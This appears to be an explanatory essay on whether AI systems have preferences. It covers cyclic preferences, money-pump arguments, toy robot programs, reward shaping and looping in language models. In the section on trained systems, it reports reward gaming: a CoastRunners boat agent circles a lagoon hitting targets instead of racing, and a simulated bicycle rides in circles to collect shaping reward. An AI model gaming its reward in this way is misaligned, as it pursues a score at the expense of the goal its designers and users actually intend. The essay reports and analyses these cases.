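# Do existing AI systems have preferences? Loops, cyclic choices and what behaviour reveals

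## What is a preference, and what would a cyclic one be?

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another, such as having tea above having coffee. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word in roughly this way, though they disagree about what must be true of a person, an animal or a machine before it applies. Companies that build AI systems already apply it to their products. In its June 2026 report on the language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic mentions "somewhat different preferences than previous models", such as a greater liking for creative and narrative tasks.

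A very small program shows how hard it can be to tell whether the word fits:

```
if the state is A, go to B
if the state is B, go to C
if the state is C, go to A
```

Starting from A, this program moves to B, then to C, then back to A, and repeats these moves forever. An observer who saw only the moves might infer preferences from them, as people do from each other's choices. The program gave up A for B, so the observer would conclude that it prefers B to A. By the same reasoning, it would prefer C to B and A to C, so its preferences would form a cycle.

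The reading treats "moves from A to B" as if it meant "prefers B to A", but an agent can move to B without preferring it. A traveller changes trains at a bleak junction without preferring the junction to home. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *a confusion about preference orderings* that an agent in A that likes C best, and can reach C only through B, will go to B even if it likes B less than A. So the loop might be a circular preference, a preference for something other than the three states (such as staying in motion), or no preference at all.

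### Rankings and numbers

Logicians usually start from the relation "at least as good as", which holds between two outcomes. An outcome is whatever the agent ranks, which may be the state of the world at one time or a whole history (a complete sequence of states and actions). Under the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an agent prefers A to B when it ranks A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A. It is indifferent when it ranks each at least as good as the other.

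Most of the theory adds two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for "at least as good as".

Completeness fails for a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The person has no common basis for comparing the two, which is different from judging them equally bad. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defends completeness for machines by arguing that an agent must act, and that in acting it prefers one outcome to the other, at least implicitly. But a program that always takes the left-hand option also acts on every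 pair, and it is far from obvious that it ranks anything by doing so.

A cyclic preference breaks transitivity, as when an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. People can have one without being confused about any single comparison. The encyclopedia repeats an example by the philosopher Schumm, in which someone chooses between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding one red, one green and one blue ball. Between boxes 1 and 2, she sees a difference only in the red balls, and box 1 has the prettier one. Between boxes 2 and 3, she sees a difference only in the green balls, and box 2 has the prettier one. Between boxes 3 and 1, she sees a difference only in the blue balls, and box 3 has the prettier one. She therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. This can happen because some differences are too small for her to notice. The red ball in box 3, for instance, falls between the other two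 reds and looks the same as either, although those two look different from each other.

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. Only the order of the numbers matters here. If someone prefers apples to pears and pears to quinces, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking as well as 100, 7 and 0 do. With finitely many outcomes, every complete and transitive ranking has such a function. If the ranking also covers gambles and meets some further axioms, one can choose the numbers so that the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers then matter too.

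No utility function can represent a cycle. It would have to satisfy:

u(B) > u(A) and u(C) > u(B), and therefore u(C) > u(A);

u(A) > u(C).

The two lines contradict each other whatever the numbers are, and a longer cycle leads to the same kind of contradiction. So a system that gives each option one fixed score and picks the higher-scoring one cannot choose in a circle. A system can easily do so if its scores change between choices or depend on what else is on offer.

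### Three swaps, three cents

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the trader, that leaves her with what she started with but less money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates it with fruit. A trader prefers apple to pear, pear to quince and quince to apple. Suppose she would pay at least one cent for each swap to a fruit she prefers, and she walks into a shop with an apple and ten cents.

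The dealer offers a quince for her apple and one cent. She prefers quince to apple, so she accepts and has nine cents left. He then offers a pear for the quince and another cent, and she accepts again, leaving her with eight. Finally he offers an apple for the pear and a third cent. She accepts and has an apple again, but only seven cents. Her preferences have not changed, so the dealer can repeat the cycle, and after ten swaps she has a quince and no money.

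Her losses depend on several assumptions about her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she must be able to weigh fruit and money together, and however much she has already paid, there must always be some further sum she would give for the next swap. She also has to care about the money, or she has lost nothing. AI Impacts notes that, for the same reason, such arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Finally, she has to take each offer as it comes. A trader who plans ahead can refuse this series of offers, though *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, constructs others designed to exploit her too.

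### Three things the word can mean

These definitions specify the structure of a preference, but not which feature of an agent has that structure. People use the word "preference" for at least three different features.

The least demanding definition of a preference is a stable disposition to choose. An agent prefers apples to pears if it reliably takes the apple when it could have either. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping all mention of mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but the proposal suits machines, whose mental states are disputed. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) test twenty language models and define preferences as "dispositions to choose one thing over another", which lets them leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. They make each model carry out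 the task it picks, so that the choice has a consequence. They also randomise which task comes first, because a habit of picking the first option is stable but is not a preference for one task over another.

A more demanding definition of preference requires an internal ranking that produces the choices. For example, two programs might choose between pairs of fruit. The first stores three rules: take apple over pear, pear over quince, and apple over quince. The second stores a number for each fruit (apple 3, pear 2, quince 1) and takes the fruit with the higher number. Both make the same choice from every pair, but only the second contains a ranking. Editing them reveals the difference. If someone changes the first program's last rule to "take quince over apple", it will choose in a circle, but no change to the three numbers will make the second program do that.

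Nobody writes preferences into a trained neural network as rules or numbers, so researchers have to search for them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) look for an internal state that tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context, rather than what the thing is like. They call this an evaluative representation. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They set three tests for a candidate state: it should predict what the model chooses, it should shift when the model's evaluation of a task shifts, and interfering with it should change the choice.

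The third meaning is closest to everyday speech. When people say that a friend prefers the sea to the mountains, they mean an attitude that the friend has whether or not a choice ever comes up. One can prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another, although nobody gets to choose between them. Philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mentalists take preferences to be states of mind and choices to be actions. They deny that machines, plants or institutions have preferences, even when these behave just as if they were choosing by preference. Others disagree about what it takes to have such an attitude, and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) shows that the verdict on the same AI system can change with one's theory of mind.

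So "does it have preferences?" can have several correct answers, depending on what "preference" means. The program with the three fruit rules has a disposition to choose but no internal ranking, and hardly anyone would say it has an attitude. Once its last rule is edited, its dispositions are cyclic, but it still contains no ranking, cyclic or otherwise. Some psychologists hold that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the wording of the question influences the result. If they are right, a person can have a real attitude without a stored ranking behind it. Two people who agree on every fact about a language model could still disagree about whether it prefers anything, because one means a disposition and the other means an attitude.

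### The systems in question

A programmer specifies every step of a hand-written program. Anyone who can read the code of the A-B-C loop knows what it will do next and can check that it stores no ranking of the three states. By contrast, a traditional chess program contains a formula that scores positions, which a reader can also find in the code. All the facts about such programs are available, so any remaining dispute is over terminology.

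Reinforcement learning produces agents by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey by Kevin Murphy, sets out the standard account. A reward function gives a numerical score for taking a given action in a given state, and a policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. In a two-player game, the policy supplies a move for every position, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the optimal policy as the one whose moves lead to a win for the first player.

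A reward function assigns numbers to states, so by the two-line argument above it cannot rank them in a circle. But the reward function is part of training. The policy that runs afterwards may fall short of the maximum reward and need not contain a copy of the scores that shaped it. Whether the agent itself has the ranking its designers wrote down is therefore an open question.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how language models are trained. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and conversations on web forums. To continue a story well, it has to model what the characters believe and want, so it learns to simulate a great many characters. In post-training, developers give the network dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that helpful and accurate replies become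 more likely and harmful ones less so. No programmer wrote code specifying which tasks the resulting assistant should favour. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, describes such assistants as "grown" and contrasts them with normal software.

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words. The software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers on different runs. A model's disposition to choose is therefore normally a frequency. For example, it might choose an apple over a pear in eighty runs out of a hundred.

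A preference might belong to the model or to the character it plays. Post-training gives the model a default persona, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story, and they regard the two as very different types of entity, though they are unsure how complete an account of AI assistants this gives. A few lines of instruction can replace the Assistant with another persona. When Gilg and colleagues do this with several personas, including an "evil" one, the choices change with the persona even though the network stays the same.

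Developers also build language models into larger programs that record observations, plans and goals as text and feed the relevant parts back to the model before each decision. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call these language agents. In one experiment they discuss, the written description of an agent in a simulated town included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. Its behaviour depended partly on that written goal, which anyone could read or rewrite, and partly on the network.

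## Does a program that runs in a loop prefer in a circle?

A loop is a series of moves and a cyclic preference is a set of rankings, so either can occur without the other. A woman may prefer box A of Christmas ornaments to box B, B to C, and C to A without ever swapping one box for another, and a night watchman can walk the same three corridors all night without ranking them. It is hard to tell from outside whether a particular loop comes from a ranking.

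Three programs that behave the same way show why. Each steers a robot through three rooms, A, B and C, with a door between each pair. Once a minute, the program can either send the robot through a door or leave it where it is.

The list program stores the list "B, C, A" and each minute sends the robot to the next room on it, starting again when it reaches the end. It reads no other input.

The rule program stores three rules: B over A, C over B, and A over C. Each minute it compares the robot's room with every room the robot could enter, and it moves the robot if a rule favours the move, even if the move costs one cent. From A, the robot goes to B rather than C, because the rules put B above A and A above C.

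The touring program plans ten minutes ahead and picks the plan with the highest score. A plan gains one point for each arrival in a room and loses half a point for each cent spent. If plans tie, the program sends the robot to the room it has been away from longest, or to the first in alphabetical order if the robot has been to neither.

The three robots' movements look the same: when started in A, each goes to B, C, A, B, C, A and so on.

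### Two meanings of an arrow

nostalgebraist's *a confusion about preference orderings* starts from the diagrams that people draw when they argue about rational preference. Letters stand for states of the world, and an arrow from A to C means that the agent prefers C to A. He adds a stipulation on which much of the later argument depends: the states contain everything the agent cares about. It has no further preferences about the order in which it passes through them, or about when.

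The arrows in such a diagram don't always show how the agent will move, though people often infer that they do. An agent that looks one step ahead will only move along the arrows, but the planner in the previous section starts by moving against one. It goes to B, the state it likes least, because there is no other way to C.

So an arrow can stand for either a ranking or the move the agent makes once it has planned. We can't work out the agent's moves from a ranking unless we also know which moves are possible and how far ahead the agent plans. If the arrow stands for a move, the one between A and B has to be reversed merely because there is no direct route from A to C. A person who plans a scheme with several dull steps would then come to "prefer" each dull step to the one before.

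nostalgebraist thinks the ranking is the right meaning, if either is, since reinforcement learning already keeps the two apart. There the reward function scores a state whether or not the agent can reach it, and a separate value function scores it in the light of where the agent can go from there.

The touring program does not rank the rooms, so anyone who concludes from the film that it "prefers B to A" is wrong.

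Suppose the arrows do represent rankings and they run in a circle. The usual objection is that the agent will keep cycling and lose by it, but nostalgebraist asks what it could lose. By the stipulation, an agent that returns to A after ten thousand rounds is exactly as well off, by its own ranking, as one that never left. If the agent also cares about money, then A with ten dollars and A with seven are different states, and labelling both "A" is a mistake. An agent that pays a dollar a step moves from the first to the second in three steps, and it would return to its starting state only if it could also get three dollars from nowhere.

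Its inability to do so is a fact about the world, and an agent that plans can take it into account and stay off the stairs. An agent that cannot plan will go down them, but in the harmless example it would also stay in A and never reach C. On this diagnosis, the damage comes from the lack of planning rather than from the cycle.

nostalgebraist says that he is not defending cyclic preferences. In a footnote he suggests what might really be wrong with them: the arrows put the states in no overall order, so it is unclear what a planner should be trying to achieve. He regards that as a different objection from the money pump.

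### Planning does not always help

But his claim that planning protects the agent is too strong. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) describe an agent that knows every offer in advance and plans by backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last offer, then at the one before, and so on back to the first.

Suppose their agent chooses which room the robot ends up in. It starts with A and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. In the ordinary money pump, a dealer offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C plus a cent for A. The agent foresees that it would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A less a cent, which it ranks below B. It therefore takes B, refuses the second swap and pays nothing.

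The dealer can sell in a different order, and let any acceptance end the trading:

1. Keep A, for a cent.
2. Swap A for C, free.
3. Swap A for B, free.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would take B. The second offer is therefore a choice between C and B, and it would take C. So the first offer is a choice between paying a cent for A and ending up with C, and the agent prefers A even at that price. It pays a cent for the room it already had and could have kept by refusing all three offers.

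A commenter on nostalgebraist's post makes a similar mistake about planning. In the commenter's example, a waiter sells changes of pizza flavour at a dollar each, and the commenter expects a diner who knows how many offers are coming to refuse all but the last. Suppose her cycle has three flavours, she prefers each to the one before it, and each offer is for the next. With one offer left, she accepts and moves on by one flavour. With two left, she will end up two flavours on if she accepts the first and one flavour on if she refuses it, so she accepts both. With three left, she will end up back at her original flavour if she accepts the first and two flavours on if she refuses it. She prefers the original, so she accepts all three offers and pays three dollars for the pizza she started with. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss a money pump of this kind but prefer their own, because this one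 requires the agent to keep trusting its own rationality after it has made an irrational move.

### What the letters stand for

Several people replied to *a confusion about preference orderings* that the problem lay in what A, B and C stood for rather than in the preferences between them. One of them, who credits Richard Kennaway with the point about time, holds that an agent ranks whole histories of the world, including past and future. On this view, an agent that is content to go round A, B and C for ever prefers that history to the others it could bring about, and its preferences may contain no cycle. The commenter adds that this is true even if the agent pays for every round.

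Standard usage gives the reply some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the things ranked are mutually exclusive in most applications, so getting one rules out the rest. The rooms in the film are not mutually exclusive, since the robot is in A at noon and in B a minute later. The reply also fits the touring program, which ranks histories by their number of arrivals and therefore ranks them transitively.

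Another commenter says that wanting to travel from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back again, endlessly, may be silly and wasteful but is not illogical. In this commenter's view, the contradiction appears when you cannot say which of A, B and C you want, because as soon as you name one you would rather have another. A third commenter says that the stereotypical circular preference is about which state the world should be in at one particular future time.

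*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post by Richard Ngo, describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to get back to San Francisco. Her preferences are cyclic if she is ranking places and could have stayed in any of them. But they need not be cyclic if she is ranking whole histories, because she may prefer taking the round trip to staying in San Francisco.

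Ngo also notices that she never quite gets back to where she began. She is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey. Taken strictly, no sequence of choices returns anyone to the same state, and so none can show a cycle. In practice people ignore small differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call it inconsistent, although the second ice cream comes with a memory of having refused the first. Nothing in the logic of preference settles which differences to ignore. (Ngo later added a note that he is no longer confident in the definitions of coherence he used, though he stands by the broad thrust.)

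nostalgebraist was not persuaded that preferences are about whole histories. If they were, he answers, money-pump arguments would be a plain category error, because they assume an agent that makes one decision after another with preferences that stay put, and everyone would have dismissed them at once. Nobody ever faces a choice between two complete accounts of the rest of their life, either. If he did face one, he would have to work out his answer from preferences about the particular events in each.

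His last objection is that the theory would rule out almost nothing. An agent could have wildly different tastes at every moment without breaking any rule, because the labels include the moment. He says this would leave only "a bit of dull, trivial, and unmotivated mathematics".

The second objection seems the weakest. People do care about what happens over a stretch of time, and whether they get what they want can't always be judged from a single moment. Ngo relays Rohin Shah's example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. Playing only the final note, with a false memory of having played the rest, would not fulfil that wish.

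The objection about emptiness is more serious, because some ranking of histories fits any behaviour. The commenter answers it by grouping histories by the few features the agent cares about. Suppose, for example, that he likes a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays a dollar to change every Saturday and Monday. His choices go in a circle and he pays for each change, but nothing is wrong, because he gets the shirt he wants each time.

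But suppose that for next Monday he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. He holds a ticket for a red shirt on that day. He swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps that for a green one, and pays a dollar to swap the green one for red. Now he has his original ticket and a dollar less, so by his own standards he is worse off than if he had never traded. This assumes that he cares about shirts and money and not about the trading itself. If so, cyclic rankings of histories can lose him money, and the theory is not empty.

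### Changing the rooms

The example of the shirts suggests that we can find out which program is driving a robot by changing the options and seeing what it does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Discovering Agents*, where they propose defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They object that an earlier definition considers only what a system actually does, and so cannot exclude the rock.

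Here is what the three programs do when an operator interferes.

| The operator... | List program | Rule program | Touring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| offers an extra move from A to B | ignores it | accepts | accepts |
| offers an extra move from A to C | ignores it | refuses | accepts |
| locks the door from A to B | waits a minute in A, then goes to C | stays in A | goes round the other way |
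| charges one cent a move | carries on | carries on | carries on |
| charges three cents a move | carries on | stops | stops |
| asks which room the robot should be in at noon | gives no answer | ranks the rooms in a circle | treats the rooms as equal |

On film, ignoring an offer looks just like refusing it, so the operator needs both of the extra moves to tell the three apart.

The locked-door test gives the strongest reason to doubt the film as evidence of preference. The touring program cannot go from A to B, so it reverses its route, going from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and collects as many points as before. If the first film showed that the program preferred B to A, this one shows that it prefers A to B, yet nothing about the program has changed. The rule program stays in A, because the only room it can reach is C and its rules rank A above C. The list program still sends its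 commands on schedule, but "go to B" fails while "go to C" works.

We learn surprisingly little from charging a fee of one cent. All three programs now lose three cents a round, just as the trader in the fruit shop did. The list program has no record of money, so the operator is taking it from an account the program never reads. For the touring program, an arrival is worth two cents and costs one. Only the rule program, judged by its own rules, pays to return to something it already had. Raising the fee to three cents stops both the rule program and the touring program, which shows that the price affects them but doesn't show what they were buying.

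To tell those two apart, the operator can use the three offers from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz. The touring program never pays to keep the robot in A, since staying there adds no arrivals. The rule program doesn't pay either, because it considers each offer by itself and ranks A above A less a cent. If it had the same rankings but could look ahead, it would pay. A program with cyclic rankings can thus lose money to the ordinary pump if it doesn't plan ahead, or to these three offers if it does, so an operator who tries only one of the two may miss the cycle.

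The last change tests most directly whether either program prefers in a circle. The operator says he will carry the robot to one room at noon and switch it off, and he asks the program to choose between two rooms at a time. Being carried earns no points. The touring program may name a room, since its code has to break the tie, but it will not pay a cent to change its answer. The rule program picks B over A, C over B and A over C, and will pay a cent for each change. A liking for motion cannot explain this, because the robot will stay in one room.

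If the operator offers all three rooms at once, the rules don't determine a choice. Whichever room the program names, one of its rules favours another room, so the answer will depend on something like which rule comes first in the file. Some philosophers count this against cyclic preferences because they think a preference ought to guide choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that indifference doesn't guide choice either, and nobody thinks indifference is irrational.

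*a simple toy coherence theorem* supplies some mathematics for this case. Suppose that only the state at a final time T counts, and that every state is reachable from every other in one step. Write V(A) for the value of ending in A. If a policy is optimal, then at the last step:

from A it goes to B, so V(B) is at least as high as V(A) and V(C);

from B it goes to C, so V(C) is at least as high as V(A) and V(B);

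from C it goes to A, so V(A) is at least as high as V(B) and V(C).

All three values must therefore be equal, so a program that keeps looping until the end cannot be aiming at any particular final state. The post's example is a policy that always stays put, but the reasoning is the same.

The film alone is not enough for the proof. A single run shows the last step from only one room, so the operator would have to start the robot at three different times or in three different rooms. He would also have to know that nothing before T counts, because if a program can score points on the way, as the touring program does, any policy is optimal for some set of points. An indifferent program would have equal values, so he still needs the one-cent fee, charged for the final room and not for the moves, to tell indifference from a cycle.

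### What the loop is evidence of

If the operator sees only the loop, they learn only that these moves were possible and that whatever produces them did not stop. Adding a goal makes the explanation less simple, which counts against it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) computes the probability that a moving object is an agent, given its path on a grid. A "device" responds in a fixed way to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of four coloured balloons but can make mistakes. The two explanations start with equal probability. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than two hundred million times as likely under the device explanation as under the agent explanation.

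This verdict is right for the list program. But the same calculation would probably also classify the touring program as a device, because all four candidate goals were balloons and none was to keep moving. The method can only find goals that someone has included as candidates, so the film alone can neither establish a goal nor rule one out.

To show a cyclic preference, the operator would do better to set the loop aside and offer the program two rooms at a time for noon, each requiring the same number of moves. He would repeat each question with the options in a different order, in case the program just takes whichever comes first. He would charge a small fee for changing the answer, to rule out indifference, and then a large one, to check that the program responds to price at all. If the program still picks B over A, C over B and A over C, its choices run in a circle, whether or not the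 robot has ever gone round the rooms. The rule program would give the same answers even if locked doors kept the robot from moving between rooms.

Some philosophers would still not call the result a preference. Sobel (1997), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, distinguishes pairwise preferences, which are certain hypothetical choices, from preferences proper, which are relations between actual valuations. He argues that pairwise preferences can cycle even in a rational agent, but that preferences proper cannot cycle at all. Donald Davidson compared "prefers" with "longer than". If someone reported three sticks, each longer than the next and the last longer than the first, we would conclude that he was not measuring length. On that view, the rule program's three rules about rooms do not express a preference. Samuelson's definition depends only on what a system chooses, so under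 it the program has cyclic preferences.

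## What do loops in trained systems show?

The loops in this section arose without being programmed, in systems that had learned from rewards or from text. Several of the loops surprised the people who had trained the systems. Those people knew what they had rewarded, or roughly what text they had used, so they could look for a loop's cause in the training as well as in the behaviour.

### A boat and a bicycle

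CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to raise the score. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

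The boat has more points each time it comes round, so its loop doesn't require a circular preference among the three targets, though someone who saw only its position might infer one. Like the touring program in the previous section, the agent may rank whole histories by their points, and such a ranking contains no cycle. The post describes no trial in which anyone moved the targets, so we don't know whether the boat would have followed them or kept circling in the empty lagoon.

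Randløv and Alstrøm met a similar problem eighteen years earlier, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They wanted a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

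Suppose the circle has a radius of 30 metres, the goal is far away, and the bicycle earns one point for each metre it gets closer. On each lap, it earns 60 points for getting 60 metres closer and loses none for getting 60 metres farther away, so it can keep gaining points for as long as it stays upright. If it also lost a point for each metre it moved away, each lap would total zero points.

### What a lap is worth

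Engineers call such extra rewards shaping. They add them because a learner rewarded only at the goal gets very little guidance until it happens to get there. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, presents their result with a small example. A bicycle loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. The bicycle now gains 2 points for moving forward and loses 1 for moving back, so it gains a point every time it goes forward and back. With no limit on the number of moves, it can gain more this way than by reaching the goal.

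The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to base the extra reward for a move on the change in potential:

extra reward for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for each step it waits. When γ is 1, a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one.

Take three rooms with potentials Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(C) = 5, and let γ be 1. The extra rewards are:

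A to B: 2 − 0 = 2

B to C: 5 − 2 = 3

C to A: 0 − 5 = −5

The differences in potential around any loop add up to zero, however many states the loop contains, because the sum includes each potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

If we drop the penalty, as Randløv and Alstrøm did, the move from C to A scores 0 and each lap earns 5 points. No potentials could have produced these rewards. B's potential would have to be 2 higher than A's, and C's 3 higher than B's, which would put C's 5 above A's. But a score of 0 for moving from C to A requires C and A to have the same potential.

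So if the rewards for moves add up to more than zero over a lap, they cannot be the differences between fixed scores for the states. The designer may still have ranked the states consistently. Suppose the move from C to A loses 1 point instead of 5. Each upward move earns points and the downward move loses them, which fits a ranking of C above B above A. But the penalty is too small to cancel the gains, so a lap earns 4 points. Rewards for being in a state can also add up lap after lap. In all these cases, an agent that tries to maximise its total reward ranks histories consistently, placing those with more laps higher.

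When γ is less than 1, the plain sum round a lap is no longer zero. With γ at 0.9, the three rewards become 1.8, 2.5 and −5, which add up to −0.7. But the agent discounts the later ones, and for a lap that starts in A the total is 1.8 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0. Over an endless run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ... = −Φ(s₀)

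When the shaping rewards are added up, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The agent gets the same total from shaping whichever route it takes, so shaping gives it no reason to choose one route over another. Any policy that is optimal with the extra rewards is therefore optimal without them, and vice versa. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that shaping leaves the ranking of all policies by their returns unchanged.

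Ng and his colleagues also proved a partial converse. *Reward Shaping* explains that, under an assumption about how moves lead from one state to another, no other kind of added reward preserves the set of optimal policies.

DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward that was not based on potentials and so changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. This description fits if the researchers' goal of winning the race is treated as the original reward. But the points were the game's own score, and OpenAI had not added them to a reward for winning, so the agent was never given the reward that circling failed to maximise.

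The theorem is about optimal policies, which a learner may not find. Müller and Kudenko show that how much shaping helps depends on the agent's initial estimates of the value of its actions, and that shifting the potentials can speed up learning without changing the preferences they encode. A system can therefore loop because it has learned badly, even when nothing is wrong with its reward.

### Models that repeat themselves

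Language models have repeated themselves since their early days. In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem, which they called neural text degeneration. Text tends to become generic and repetitive when the software generating it keeps choosing highly probable continuations. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable next piece of text, and at temperature 1 it picks at random according to the model's probabilities.

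Later models looped less, but the problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose output it had learned from looped in 4%. That small model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

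In one case the small model had to pair twelve letters into six two-letter words and find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. It counted the pairings correctly, then repeated endlessly that each word is a sorted pair. When Pipis and colleagues gave the text before the final loop to the larger model, it continued from there and made substantial progress. So that text wasn't enough to make every model that continued it loop.

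To find the cause, they trained a small network on walks through a simple map. One road leads from the start to a junction, and five roads leave the junction, one of them towards the goal. At each step, the walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. The network easily learns to return but has great trouble learning which of the five roads is right, so it spreads the 0.7 evenly over them and gives each 0.14.

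At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable single move. At the junction, that move is back to the start, which has a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.14 for each alternative, so the walk repeatedly goes from the start to the junction and back. The trained network did much the same and reached the goal in only 5.48% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from picking a road at random.

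Someone watching this loop might conclude that the network prefers the start to any of the five roads. But if it has the probabilities in this calculation, then at temperature 1 it takes one of those roads on 70% of its visits to the junction. The same network can seem to have different preferences depending on the temperature, which is set outside the network, and on whether the observer counts "go forward" as one option or five.

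Pipis and colleagues also got loops without any hard choice. In a second set of walks, the walker picks one of the five roads at random and returns to the start if that road is wrong. An ideal network would give each road a probability of 0.2. The trained network made small errors, which tended to favour the same roads at each visit to the junction. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable road, so even these tiny differences led to repetition. On average, the network took its most-visited road about twelve times per walk. At higher temperatures, it reached the goal about 99% of the time.

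Once a loop has begun, it can strengthen itself. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that went back and forth between the start and the junction, the network's probability of returning rose towards 1 as a loop continued. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in full-sized reasoning models. At the start of a loop, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. In later rounds, its internal states at the same words became nearly identical from one round to the next.

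Researchers gave models 700 problems of kinds that tend to produce loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. The models accessed through online services, most of them from 2025, looped on about 5% to 23% of the problems. The worst of the other models looped on 62%. In reasoning models, repeated statements often followed an impasse, and words such as "But" and "Wait" clustered just before the loop. The ideas usually began to repeat before the wording did.

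Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and a model's size, but their figures differ by model family. In one family, the looping rate falls from 62% to 50% as the models grow from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and in another it stays close to 30%. Greater size may reduce looping only when the loop comes from something the smaller model failed to learn.

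Language models can also produce exact two-step cycles. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and others in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, and the text settled into alternating between two versions. The model was instructed to reword whatever it received and could not leave the text alone, so the cycle does not show that it prefers each version to the other.

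### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, which it had given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. One transcript contained the spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process settles into from many different starting points.

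There is a reasonable case for calling this a preference. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, including some harmful tasks and roles. If a colleague kept bringing conversations back to one subject, even when she was supposed to be working on something else, we would say that she liked the subject. When Anthropic showed the model the transcripts, the model wrote that such exchanges were joyous, if it had experiences at all, and that they should continue. These comments are weak evidence, because a tendency to write warmly about consciousness would also affect them.

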